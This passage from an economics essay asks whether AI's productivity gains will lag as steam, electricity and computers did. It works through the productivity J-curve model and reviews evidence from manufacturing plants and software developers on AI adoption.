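*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares the computer with steam and electricity by applying the same kind of growth accounting to all three. The table combines Crafts's figures for electricity and IT from that paper with his revised estimates for steam from 2003. The steam figures include railways and refer to growth in output per worker, while the others refer to growth in total output.

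| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| IT, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| IT, US | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| IT, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

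When Solow made his remark, IT was already contributing more to American growth than steam had ever contributed to British growth. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists had expected so much so soon. The comparison slightly overstates IT's relative contribution, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines or motors. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds almost 0.2 points to IT's contribution. Without it, IT's contribution before 1995 would still be much larger than steam's and roughly equal to electricity's.

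Only electricity shows a large gain from reorganisation in these figures. New factory layouts account for about 0.7 of the 0.98 points that electricity contributed in the 1920s. Crafts found nothing comparable for IT, though he thought some such gains might have gone unmeasured.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. In Britain it did not catch up with water power until 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Crafts puts the yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill at about £20 in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, once engineers could build reliable high-pressure engines. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's later research, lists gradual improvement, falling equipment prices and organisational change as causes of delay.

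Crafts puts steam's largest effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. He calls the effect of IT "quite fast" but gives no number. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), he again describes only the lags of steam and electricity as substantial.

Whether the lags shortened depends on when one starts counting. The surge of 1995 came about 25 years after the first microprocessor (1971), a much shorter lag than electricity's. But it came about 45 years after the first commercial computers went on sale (1951), which is no shorter. The lag for steam also depends on the starting point. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than half a century before Watt's patent, and counting from then gives a lag of about 140 years.

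Three cases would be weak evidence for a general law even if everyone agreed on the dates. Historians chose them because they eventually changed whole economies, and technologies that spread that widely have usually taken a long time to do so. Technologies that paid off within five years because they fitted existing routines would be just as informative, as would those that firms spent decades reorganising around without ever recovering the cost. The trend also depends on the disputed dates. With lags of 80, 40 and 25 years, each new technology seems to pay off sooner than the last, but if the third lag was 45 years, the wait seems to have stopped shrinking a century ago.

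## The J-curve model, worked through

The idea behind the productivity J-curve is that part of the long wait for computers to raise productivity may have existed only in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modeled this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* and estimated how far off the official American figures were. Their 2018 working paper of the same title explains the same model at greater length.

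The J-curve model describes errors in measuring productivity gains, and it does not predict how long the gains take to arrive. The curve by itself therefore does not support the lag argument, even though measured productivity stays low for years before it rises.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A hypothetical country produces 100 units of output a year. For five years its firms divert 4 units' worth of work a year into redesigning themselves around a new technology. Statisticians do not count the redesign as output, so measured output falls to 96. By the end of year five, the firms own 20 units of intangible capital. In year six they stop redesigning, and the new routines start to bring in 3 extra units a year. Nobody works longer hours or buys more machines at any point, and the routines never go out of date.

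| Period | Measured output | Uncounted redesign | True output | Error in measured TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | None |
| Years 1–5 | 96 | 4 | 100 | 4% too low |
| Year 6 onwards | 103 | 0 | 103 | 3% too high |

Because hours and machines stay the same, official TFP changes by the same percentage as measured output. It falls by 4% in the first year and jumps by 7.3% in year six. The firms are as efficient in the first year as they were before, and official TFP falls only because they have switched some of their effort to work that measured output leaves out.

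The jump is partly an illusion too. The country can spend the 3 extra units, but they are a 15% annual return on an investment of 20 units, much as rent is a return on the cost of a building. Official TFP growth counts them as an improvement that required no investment, because the routines are not included in the inputs. The firms need six years and eight months of these returns to recover what they spent.

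### Where the two errors come from

Ordinary growth accounting starts from an equation for what a country can produce:

Y = A F(K, L)

Y is measured output, K is tangible capital such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. F describes how much a given combination of capital and labour can produce, and A is TFP. Economists cannot observe A, so they calculate its growth as a remainder:

g_A = g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (wL/Y) g_L

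Each g is a yearly growth rate, r is what a unit of capital earns, and w is the wage. The bracketed terms are the shares of output that go to capital owners and workers. If workers receive two-thirds of output, 3% more labour should produce 2% more output. The method assumes that doubling every input doubles output and that competition is perfect, so each input earns what it adds to output.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then add intangible capital to both sides of the first equation:

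Y + φI_U = A∗ F∗(K, U, L)

The left side contains the output that statisticians miss. I_U is the amount of intangible capital that firms build in a year, and φ is its price. The right side contains the input they miss, U, which is the stock of intangible capital already in use. Asterisks mark the true versions of A and F. In the illustration, φI_U is 4 in each of the first five years and U reaches 20.

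The share of true output that goes uncounted is η = φI_U/(Y + φI_U), which is 4% in the illustration. Growth in true TFP is then:

g_A∗ = (1 − η) [g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (wL/Y) g_L − (r_U U/Y) g_U] + η g_I

Here r_U is what a unit of intangible capital earns, and g_I is the growth rate of intangible investment. The first three terms in the square brackets are the same as g_A, the official figure. Subtracting true growth from official growth therefore leaves:

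g_A − g_A∗ = η (g_A − g_I) + (1 − η) (r_U U/Y) g_U

The first part is the error from missing output, which is negative and makes the official figure too low whenever intangible investment grows faster than official TFP. The second part is the error from missing input, which is positive and makes the official figure too high as long as the stock of intangible capital grows.

Suppose that 4% of true output goes uncounted, intangible investment grows by 26% a year, and official TFP grows by 1%. The first part is 0.04 × (1 − 26), or −1 percentage point. If the stock of intangible capital is still small, earning 1% of measured output and growing by 30% a year, the second part is about +0.3 points. Official TFP growth is then 0.7 points too low.

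Some years later, intangible investment might be growing by only 3% a year, while the stock earns 5% of output and grows by 8%. The first part has shrunk to about −0.1 points and the second has risen to about +0.4, so official growth is now 0.3 points too high.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the errors to come in this order because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it, so spending is high while the stock is still small. The algebra alone doesn't require this order.

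For their estimates they need a version that fits the available data. Economists can rarely observe what capital earns, so they usually assign to tangible capital all the output that does not go to workers. This wrongly credits buildings and machines with the income from intangible capital. After correcting for that, and assuming that intangible capital grows as fast as tangible capital, the researchers get a simpler equation:

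g_A∗ = (1 − η) g_A + η (g_I − g_K)

In this version, official figures understate TFP growth only if the growth rate of intangible investment exceeds the sum of the growth rates of the capital stock and official TFP. Firms can therefore spend heavily on intangible capital every year without causing much error in the figures, if the spending is steady.

### Reading intangible capital from share prices

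Nobody records η, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. Suppose a company buys computers for $1 million and spends $9 million worth of staff time learning to use them well. Its accounts list an asset of $1 million. If investors understand what it has built, they will value the company at $10 million more than before. In the paper's notation, z is the price of the computers, φ is the value of the intangible capital that comes with them, and λ is what investors think the two are worth together. The ratio λ/z, or (φ + z)/z, is 10 in this example.

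Economists can estimate the ratio by comparing the market values of many firms with the assets on their books. For research and development (R&D), the equation is:

market value = β₀ + β₁ × total assets + β₂ × R&D stock + industry effect for that year + error

The R&D stock is a firm's accumulated research spending, minus depreciation, and β₂ is the estimate of λ/z. The data are about 267,000 yearly observations of listed American firms from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, as it should be if investors price firms correctly. A dollar of R&D stock was associated with $2.20 to $2.80 of market value, or $1.50 to $2.00 when the regression also accounted for past spending on sales and administration.

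The J-curve study lacked comparable data on individual firms' computers and software, so it uses a ratio from older studies. Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with up to $10 of market value at more than 1,000 American firms. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. The J-curve study's main results assume $10.

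### Large errors for software, small ones for hardware

| Type of investment | True TFP compared with official TFP | Date |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | 1.6% lower | End of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | 3.2% higher | End of 2016 |
| Software | 12.4% higher | Start of 2017 |
| Hardware and software together | 15.9% higher | End of 2017 |

R&D causes almost no error in official TFP growth, even though each dollar of R&D comes with roughly another dollar of intangible capital, because American firms have invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades. Software spending, however, kept growing faster than other investment. In the late 1990s, software alone caused official figures to understate TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year. That error had almost disappeared by 2010 but had grown again to 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

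Hardware is further along its J-curve. Firms slowed their hardware purchases after the dot-com crash and again in the recession that began in 2007. By the end of the period, hardware was causing official figures to overstate TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a presentation of the same research, gives a slightly higher total for hardware, 3.7%.

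These errors do not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–17. It fell even more with the hidden investment included, from 2.20% to 0.71%. As Syverson points out, mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the error changes at the right time and in the right direction. People who blame weak figures on uncounted investment therefore have to show that such investment has sped up.

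Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the effect of AI "small but growing", though their estimate for it is rougher. American output grew by 0.55 percentage points a year less in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. Uncounted spending would account for the whole shortfall if it came to between $2.70 and $4.10 for each of those dollars. The researchers thought this plausible for 2017, given the ratio for computers, but AI investment in earlier years was too small to have had much effect. In 2022 Syverson still thought AI "might just now" be creating enough measurement error to matter.

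### What else a high share price can mean

All these results depend on investors knowing what a firm's routines are worth. Cummins (2005) doubts that they do in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*. Investors need information about intangible capital to value it, and they lack that information because such capital is so hard to value. By the share-price method, the internet company Yahoo! had more than $100 billion of intangible capital in 2000 and less than a third of that in 2003. Yahoo! may have lost some valuable routines in those years, but most people would attribute the 2000 figure to a bubble in share prices.

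Cummins valued firms using financial analysts' profit forecasts as well as share prices. He also allowed for the possibility that a firm's value and its investment influence each other. A successful new product, for example, raises a company's share price and also leads it to buy more computers, so a simple comparison overstates the computers' value. His estimate of the return on computer-related intangible capital was still sizeable, but it was imprecise and much smaller than earlier estimates. He got much larger estimates when he used the simpler method.

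Analysts were also too optimistic in the late 1990s, so his alternative has its own bias. Some evidence also suggests that the high valuations reflected more than enthusiasm for technology. In *Intangible Assets*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (1998) found that computers raised market values most at firms that had also adopted certain ways of organising work. A bubble in technology shares would have raised the value of firms with many computers whether or not they had reorganised. However, firms that adopt such practices may simply have better managers, and investors may be paying for the managers.

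Market power is a separate problem, because the model assumes perfect competition. If customers have no alternative, a company can charge high prices, and its shares will be worth more than its assets even if it has never redesigned anything. These high prices move money from customers to shareholders without making the country more productive.

In *Rents and Intangible Capital*, Crouzet and Eberly (2023) divide the gap between firms' valuations and their investment into the value of intangible capital, excess profits on physical capital, and excess profits on intangible capital. They find that intangible capital matters a great deal, especially in fast-growing sectors, so market power alone does not explain the gap well. But investors also pay for excess profits on intangible capital, which the J-curve estimates would count as more intangible capital.

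The pattern of ownership fits either account. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) estimates that IT-related intangible capital made up about 25% of firms' assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share of it. These firms may be unusually good at reorganising, or they may face little competition.

Both objections affect the size of the error more than its direction. As long as the amount of intangible capital per dollar of computers stays steady, whatever that amount is, official TFP growth is too low whenever intangible investment grows faster than the sum of the growth rates of the capital stock and official TFP. But the 15.9% depends heavily on the assumption that each dollar of hardware or software comes with nine dollars of intangible capital. The error is roughly proportional to this ratio, so if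 the true amount were four dollars, the 12.4% for software would shrink to about 6%, and if it were one dollar, to less than 2%.

### Two countries, four months apart

Adding a second country to the illustration shows how much advantage a short lead would give. This rival also produces 100 units a year and goes through the same redesign, but starts four months after the leader.

During the first four months, the leader has begun its redesign and the rival has not. The leader's measured output is 96 a year and the rival's is 100, so the leader falls 1.33 units behind. For the next four years and eight months, both countries produce 96 a year. The leader then finishes and rises to 103 while the rival spends another four months at 96, so the leader gains 2.33 units on the rival. After that, both produce 103 a year permanently. The rival's cumulative output ends up 1 unit lower than the leader's,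 or 1% of one year's output.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. The leader gets the permanent gain of 3 units a year for an extra third of a year, or 1 unit in total. The rival would lose that 1 unit however long the redesign took. With a lead of seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, the rival would lose 1.75 units.

The result depends on the assumption that the two countries follow identical paths, so being ahead brings no further advantage. If the leader could use its early profits to invest more, or win customers who then stayed, the gap might keep growing, as it does in models with this kind of feedback. The assumption also leaves out an advantage for the rival, which might copy the leader's best routines and finish its own redesign sooner.

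The loss is also small because the gain is only 3%. If the new technology tripled output to 300 units a year, the leader would produce three times as much as its rival over the same four months, a difference of about 67 units. So the lag argument holds only if the gain is modest or arrives gradually enough that a four-month gap never matters much. The rival would still be vulnerable if a long redesign ended in a sudden, large gain.

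### Hidden gains and delayed gains

Gains that have not arrived are easily confused with gains that statisticians cannot measure. Only delayed gains support the lag argument. If the gains have arrived but are uncounted, an advantage can be growing while measured productivity looks weak.

At the end of year five in the illustration, the leader owns 20 units of intangible capital, but official figures record only a loss of 20 units of output. A government that compared the leader with a country that had never adopted the technology would conclude that the leader was 4% poorer, shortly before it moved 3% ahead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004. Other countries' statisticians miss the same kinds of spending, so official figures understated the United States relative to its rivals only to the extent that American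 firms were building up such capital faster than firms elsewhere.

The lag argument does hold for the first five years of the illustration. The country has nothing extra to sell until year six, and half-finished changes to office routines add nothing to its military strength. But the five-year delay is an assumption, and the equations would work equally well with any other period. The J-curve therefore cannot show that AI will take decades to pay off. Evidence about the length of the delay has to come from actual cases, such as the electrified factories near the dams or the firms that needed five to seven years to benefit fully from computers.

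Syverson distinguishes the J-curve, which he calls a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon", from delays in the productivity gains, which he treats as a subject of his earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Rock. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* lists mismeasurement and slow implementation as separate explanations for weak productivity growth, and argues that slow implementation probably contributed most. So the three economists believe the gains are delayed, but for reasons that do not depend on the J-curve.

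They also listed "false hopes", the possibility that the technology will never deliver what people expect. If the redesign in the illustration fails, measured output stays at 96 for five years and then returns to 100. Until year six, nobody can tell this country from the successful one by its output.

The J-curve paper suggests a way to tell them apart, since a technology that creates no significant intangible capital is not, at that point, a general-purpose technology. But the researchers detect intangible capital through share prices, which reflect investors' hopes. Tambe and colleagues found that AI was associated with higher market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. Investors may have been right about future returns, but an unfounded boom would look the same at that stage.

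American figures for 2025 and 2026 can be read in all these ways. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the country was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI begins to produce gains. The article also notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and that the growth may have come from building data centres.

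Even if he is right about the timing, his own model implies that official TFP growth overstates true TFP growth during a harvest, because statisticians record some of the return on earlier spending as greater efficiency.

Other estimates show less growth to explain. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year. Frey thinks that the weakness is real and that AI will do less for productivity than computers did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's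 effect on national productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that American TFP growth turned negative in 2026, according to Feng's (2026) *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). TFP can fall during a J-curve if firms' uncounted spending is rising fast enough, but it would also fall if that spending were wasted. Jason Furman, a former White House economist whom Feng also interviewed, thinks that some firms are in the dip, most have barely started, and perhaps a tenth already use AI well. National figures average all these firms, so they cannot show whether those now in the dip are building something useful.

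## Whether AI has to wait for firms to reorganise

The lag argument's second premise is that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the computer. If so, most of AI's benefit will arrive only after firms have redesigned their work around it. Studies of individual firms and workers test this premise better than national figures do.

### Why better models might not mean faster adoption

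Narayanan and Kapoor, who described chip controls as a matter of months in a game of decades, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) why they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They call electricity a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide the process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products (innovation), and people and firms decide whether to use them (adoption). As use spreads (diffusion), firms may have to reorganise and governments may have to change the law. Better models speed up invention, but the later stages depend on how fast people can test products, learn new habits and agree on new rules.

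Testing is slow wherever mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because engineers could put them on harder roads only as the cars became safer. A sepsis prediction tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals shows why such caution matters. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

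Habits also change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies a gain of about 25% for each hour of use, so the total was small mainly because people used AI so little. Use has probably grown since 2024.

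In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion." ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently only 200 million a year later. They add that two months is too short for anyone to rebuild a working routine. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, they report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

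Users had ignored ChatGPT's thinking models for a year, even though they were better. OpenAI then made ChatGPT pick the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn when to choose them. Some delays that look like slow human habits may therefore be product faults, which the maker can fix quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against it. They concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Their four steps explain why there should be a delay, but the estimate of decades comes from the record of earlier technologies. Finding out whether AI is following that record requires looking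 at firms that have used it for some time.

### Factories that did worse before they did better

The longest record covers American manufacturers. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to nearly a decade of data on tens of thousands of businesses. The surveys defined AI as systems that learn from their surroundings to predict, recommend or decide, such as cameras that spot defective parts. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by the same team, found that only 22.8% of plants still reported any use by 2021. Managers who had not adopted AI most often cited its cost or said they had no use for it.

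Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A plant one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than a comparable plant. That comparison could mislead if struggling plants were more likely to try AI, or if managers described their use of it inaccurately. So McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not affect its productivity in any other way. The estimated loss was about 44% with this method. They stress that the larger figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on that factor, not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

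McElheran and colleagues think these losses are mostly real, and not just the measurement error of the J-curve model. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play". Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought industrial robots and shed workers, which are all signs of a disrupted production line. At older plants, about half of the loss in TFP came from giving up well-tried management practices.

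The growth came later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers of all ages that used more AI increased employment by 0.8% over four years in which the sector's employment fell by 1.5%. These results include only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that failed partly because of AI. The researchers also don't know when each plant started using AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't tell when the gains began to outweigh the losses.

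This is still the best evidence that AI requires complementary investment. It also suggests that the wait is a matter of years, as it was at the firms that bought computers in the 1980s and 1990s. However, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* is preliminary, and its December 2025 abstract no longer uses the phrase "causal evidence", which an earlier abstract applied to the J-curve. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, which an office worker can open in a browser, whereas a camera on a production line needs wiring, robots and a new routine for rejected parts.

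### Software, where the tools are best

Programmers should be able to benefit from AI with less reorganisation than almost anyone else. They already work on computers, their output is text, and AI companies have built tools for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which over 70% of developers report using AI daily. Some employers all but require it, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

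*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found very large gains among developers using AI tools, but the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then submits finished work as a pull request, which colleagues check before adding it to the project. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release that other people can install. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone on a whole task.

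| Output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Almost every developer may now be using some AI, so it is hard to find a fair comparison group. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They found no sign that adopters were becoming more active than their matches before they adopted, and ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. But developers chose when to adopt, and some may have tried a new tool because they were about to start a big project, which would have made them more active anyway.

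Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. A release needs both code and human work, such as checking the code and deciding what to ship, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if they must always come in fixed proportions. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25. With code and human effort given equal weight, a simplification for illustration, that value implies:

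output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. On these assumptions, better code-writing models soon add little to output unless AI also takes over some of the human work.

Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that developers have published more new applications since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but that little changed on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four platforms, and a growing share had hardly any users. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data cannot show which, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves,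 where some of the gains may be.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, reports a much smaller effect. Its researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of the Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in American developers' code, yet developers' quarterly output of code rose by only 3.6%. The study appeared online in January 2026, so it cannot cover the newest agents.

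He and colleagues provide the strongest case for speed. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers told the engineers to double pull requests per person within twelve months, and put no limit on their use of AI tools. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

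Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think these two methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the passage of time.

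The effect also grew with practice, from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine. Developers seem to have done more work rather than split the same work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's spending on its main AI tool also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The company also reorganised code review, one of its central procedures, within a year and while its output was growing. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. AI did much of the work under the new procedure, as the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

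It is less clear that the new procedure is as good as the old one. The share of changes that developers reversed after merging did not rise, but design flaws can take years to show. Human reviewers left a written comment on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable place for AI, so they regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would achieve. Nobody measured whether the company's customers got more useful software.

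### Could AI plan its own factory?

Factory owners who adopted electric motors needed engineers to decide where the machines should stand, and there were too few engineers. AI might itself supply the expertise firms need to adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, drafting new procedures and training staff to follow them. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gives this as a likely reply from people who expect rapid change. Employers had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt itself to the job.

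In the boldest version of the argument, employers would hire AI as they now hire remote workers. A firm can take on an accountant in another city without redesigning its offices. It gives her a login, a manager and a list of tasks, and she learns the rest by asking. An AI system that could start work the same way would fit into the firm's existing routines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI emulates it, so electricity may be the wrong comparison. It nonetheless grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

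AI companies have not yet relied on their products to do all this. OpenAI has sent its own engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, where they worked directly with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. The Detroit Edison Company did much the same in 1905, when it lent manufacturers motors and planned their installation. If AI could already fit itself into an unfamiliar business, AI companies would have less need to send engineers. They may need to send fewer as the systems improve, and a fall in the number sent per customer would be good evidence that AI had begun to supply its own complements.

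Those engineers spend part of their time finding out how a business really works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads, where models can't access it, and that each organisation may have to teach AI separately. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with an AI company. The need for tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but new employees face it too and usually overcome it within months. AI would have an advantage once it had learned, because a firm could copy it. *Lab vs. Life* cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of the AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their tacit knowledge intact. Tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to expect a long delay only if AI remains bad at learning on the job.

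Checking AI's work may take longer to speed up than the work itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that if a person must approve every AI decision, that person will either start approving decisions without really checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. The software company's reviewers seem to have moved some way towards the first outcome. Their employer could tolerate this because developers can undo a bad change to a program within hours. A bank that has approved a bad loan, or a hospital that has given the wrong drug, can't undo the mistake this way, so it has to keep slower checks or find an AI reviewer it can trust as much as a person.

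Such organisations also have a legal reason to be slow. Doctors are liable for malpractice however capable their software is. In a survey by the American Medical Association that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most doctors used AI, but many uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

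Radiologists have gone longer without being replaced by AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He adds that nobody seems to have explained this by identifying a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. If he is right, better models alone would not have changed the outcome.

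Governments can choose to change legal limits. A legislature could let an AI system sign prescriptions next year, and a country that wanted to adopt AI quickly might do so. But governments also leave serious problems unfixed for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the harm from not modernising it is obvious.

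The time needed to put up buildings and install machinery is the hardest obstacle for AI to remove. Even if AI designed a better factory in an afternoon, builders would still need time to pour the concrete and toolmakers to deliver the machines. The manufacturers in McElheran's surveys bought robots when they adopted AI, and robots take time to make and install. Medical researchers also have to wait to see what a drug does to patients. AI could reduce the number of failed designs and trials, but each factory or trial that goes ahead would take about as long as before.

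These obstacles suggest that delays will vary widely between kinds of work. In software, an employer that wanted to change quickly doubled its output in ten months while handing much of its checking to AI. In factories, the disruption lasted for years. Medicine and transport could plausibly take decades, because the speed of change there depends on regulators and builders. The premise that AI must wait for complementary investment is reasonably well supported, but the claim that this investment takes decades is much weaker for work done entirely on computers.

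A shorter delay does not by itself make a short lead valuable. In the earlier example of two countries four months apart, the rival's total loss depended on the size of the eventual gain, not on how long the redesign took. The gains currently estimated for software, such as 30% more releases, are too small and uncertain to make a seven-month lead decisive. A lead of that length would matter much more if AI removed one human bottleneck after another and the gain kept growing.

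### Firms with nothing to redesign

New firms could avoid much of the delay because they can plan every job around AI from the start, with no old procedures to dismantle. Similarly, American manufacturers in the 1920s adopted unit drive mostly in new buildings. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups might outcompete established firms, perhaps by ignoring rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws.

Some evidence fits this idea. In McElheran's data, young manufacturers coped better with AI than old ones, especially start-ups that aimed to grow. A study by He and colleagues found a similar contrast inside a single company. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully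 explain the difference.

But a new firm has to win customers. Many new applications have hardly any users, which suggests that making a product has become easier much faster than selling one has. In regulated industries, a new firm also needs permission to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They think losing the licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind.

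Even successful newcomers need time to replace the firms they beat. Suppose that companies built around AI produce 1% of a country's output today and double their share every two years, which would be extraordinarily fast for a whole economy. They would take a little over eleven years to reach half. That is much less than the forty years the dynamo took, but entrepreneurs in a rival country seven months behind would see the new firms succeed long before those firms dominated the leader's economy, and could copy them.

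## Whether early national leads in electrification lasted

Countries copied one another's electrical technology from the start, but their factories benefited at different times and to very different degrees. Electrification is therefore a good test of the lag argument's third premise, that national power comes from adopting a technology widely rather than inventing it first.

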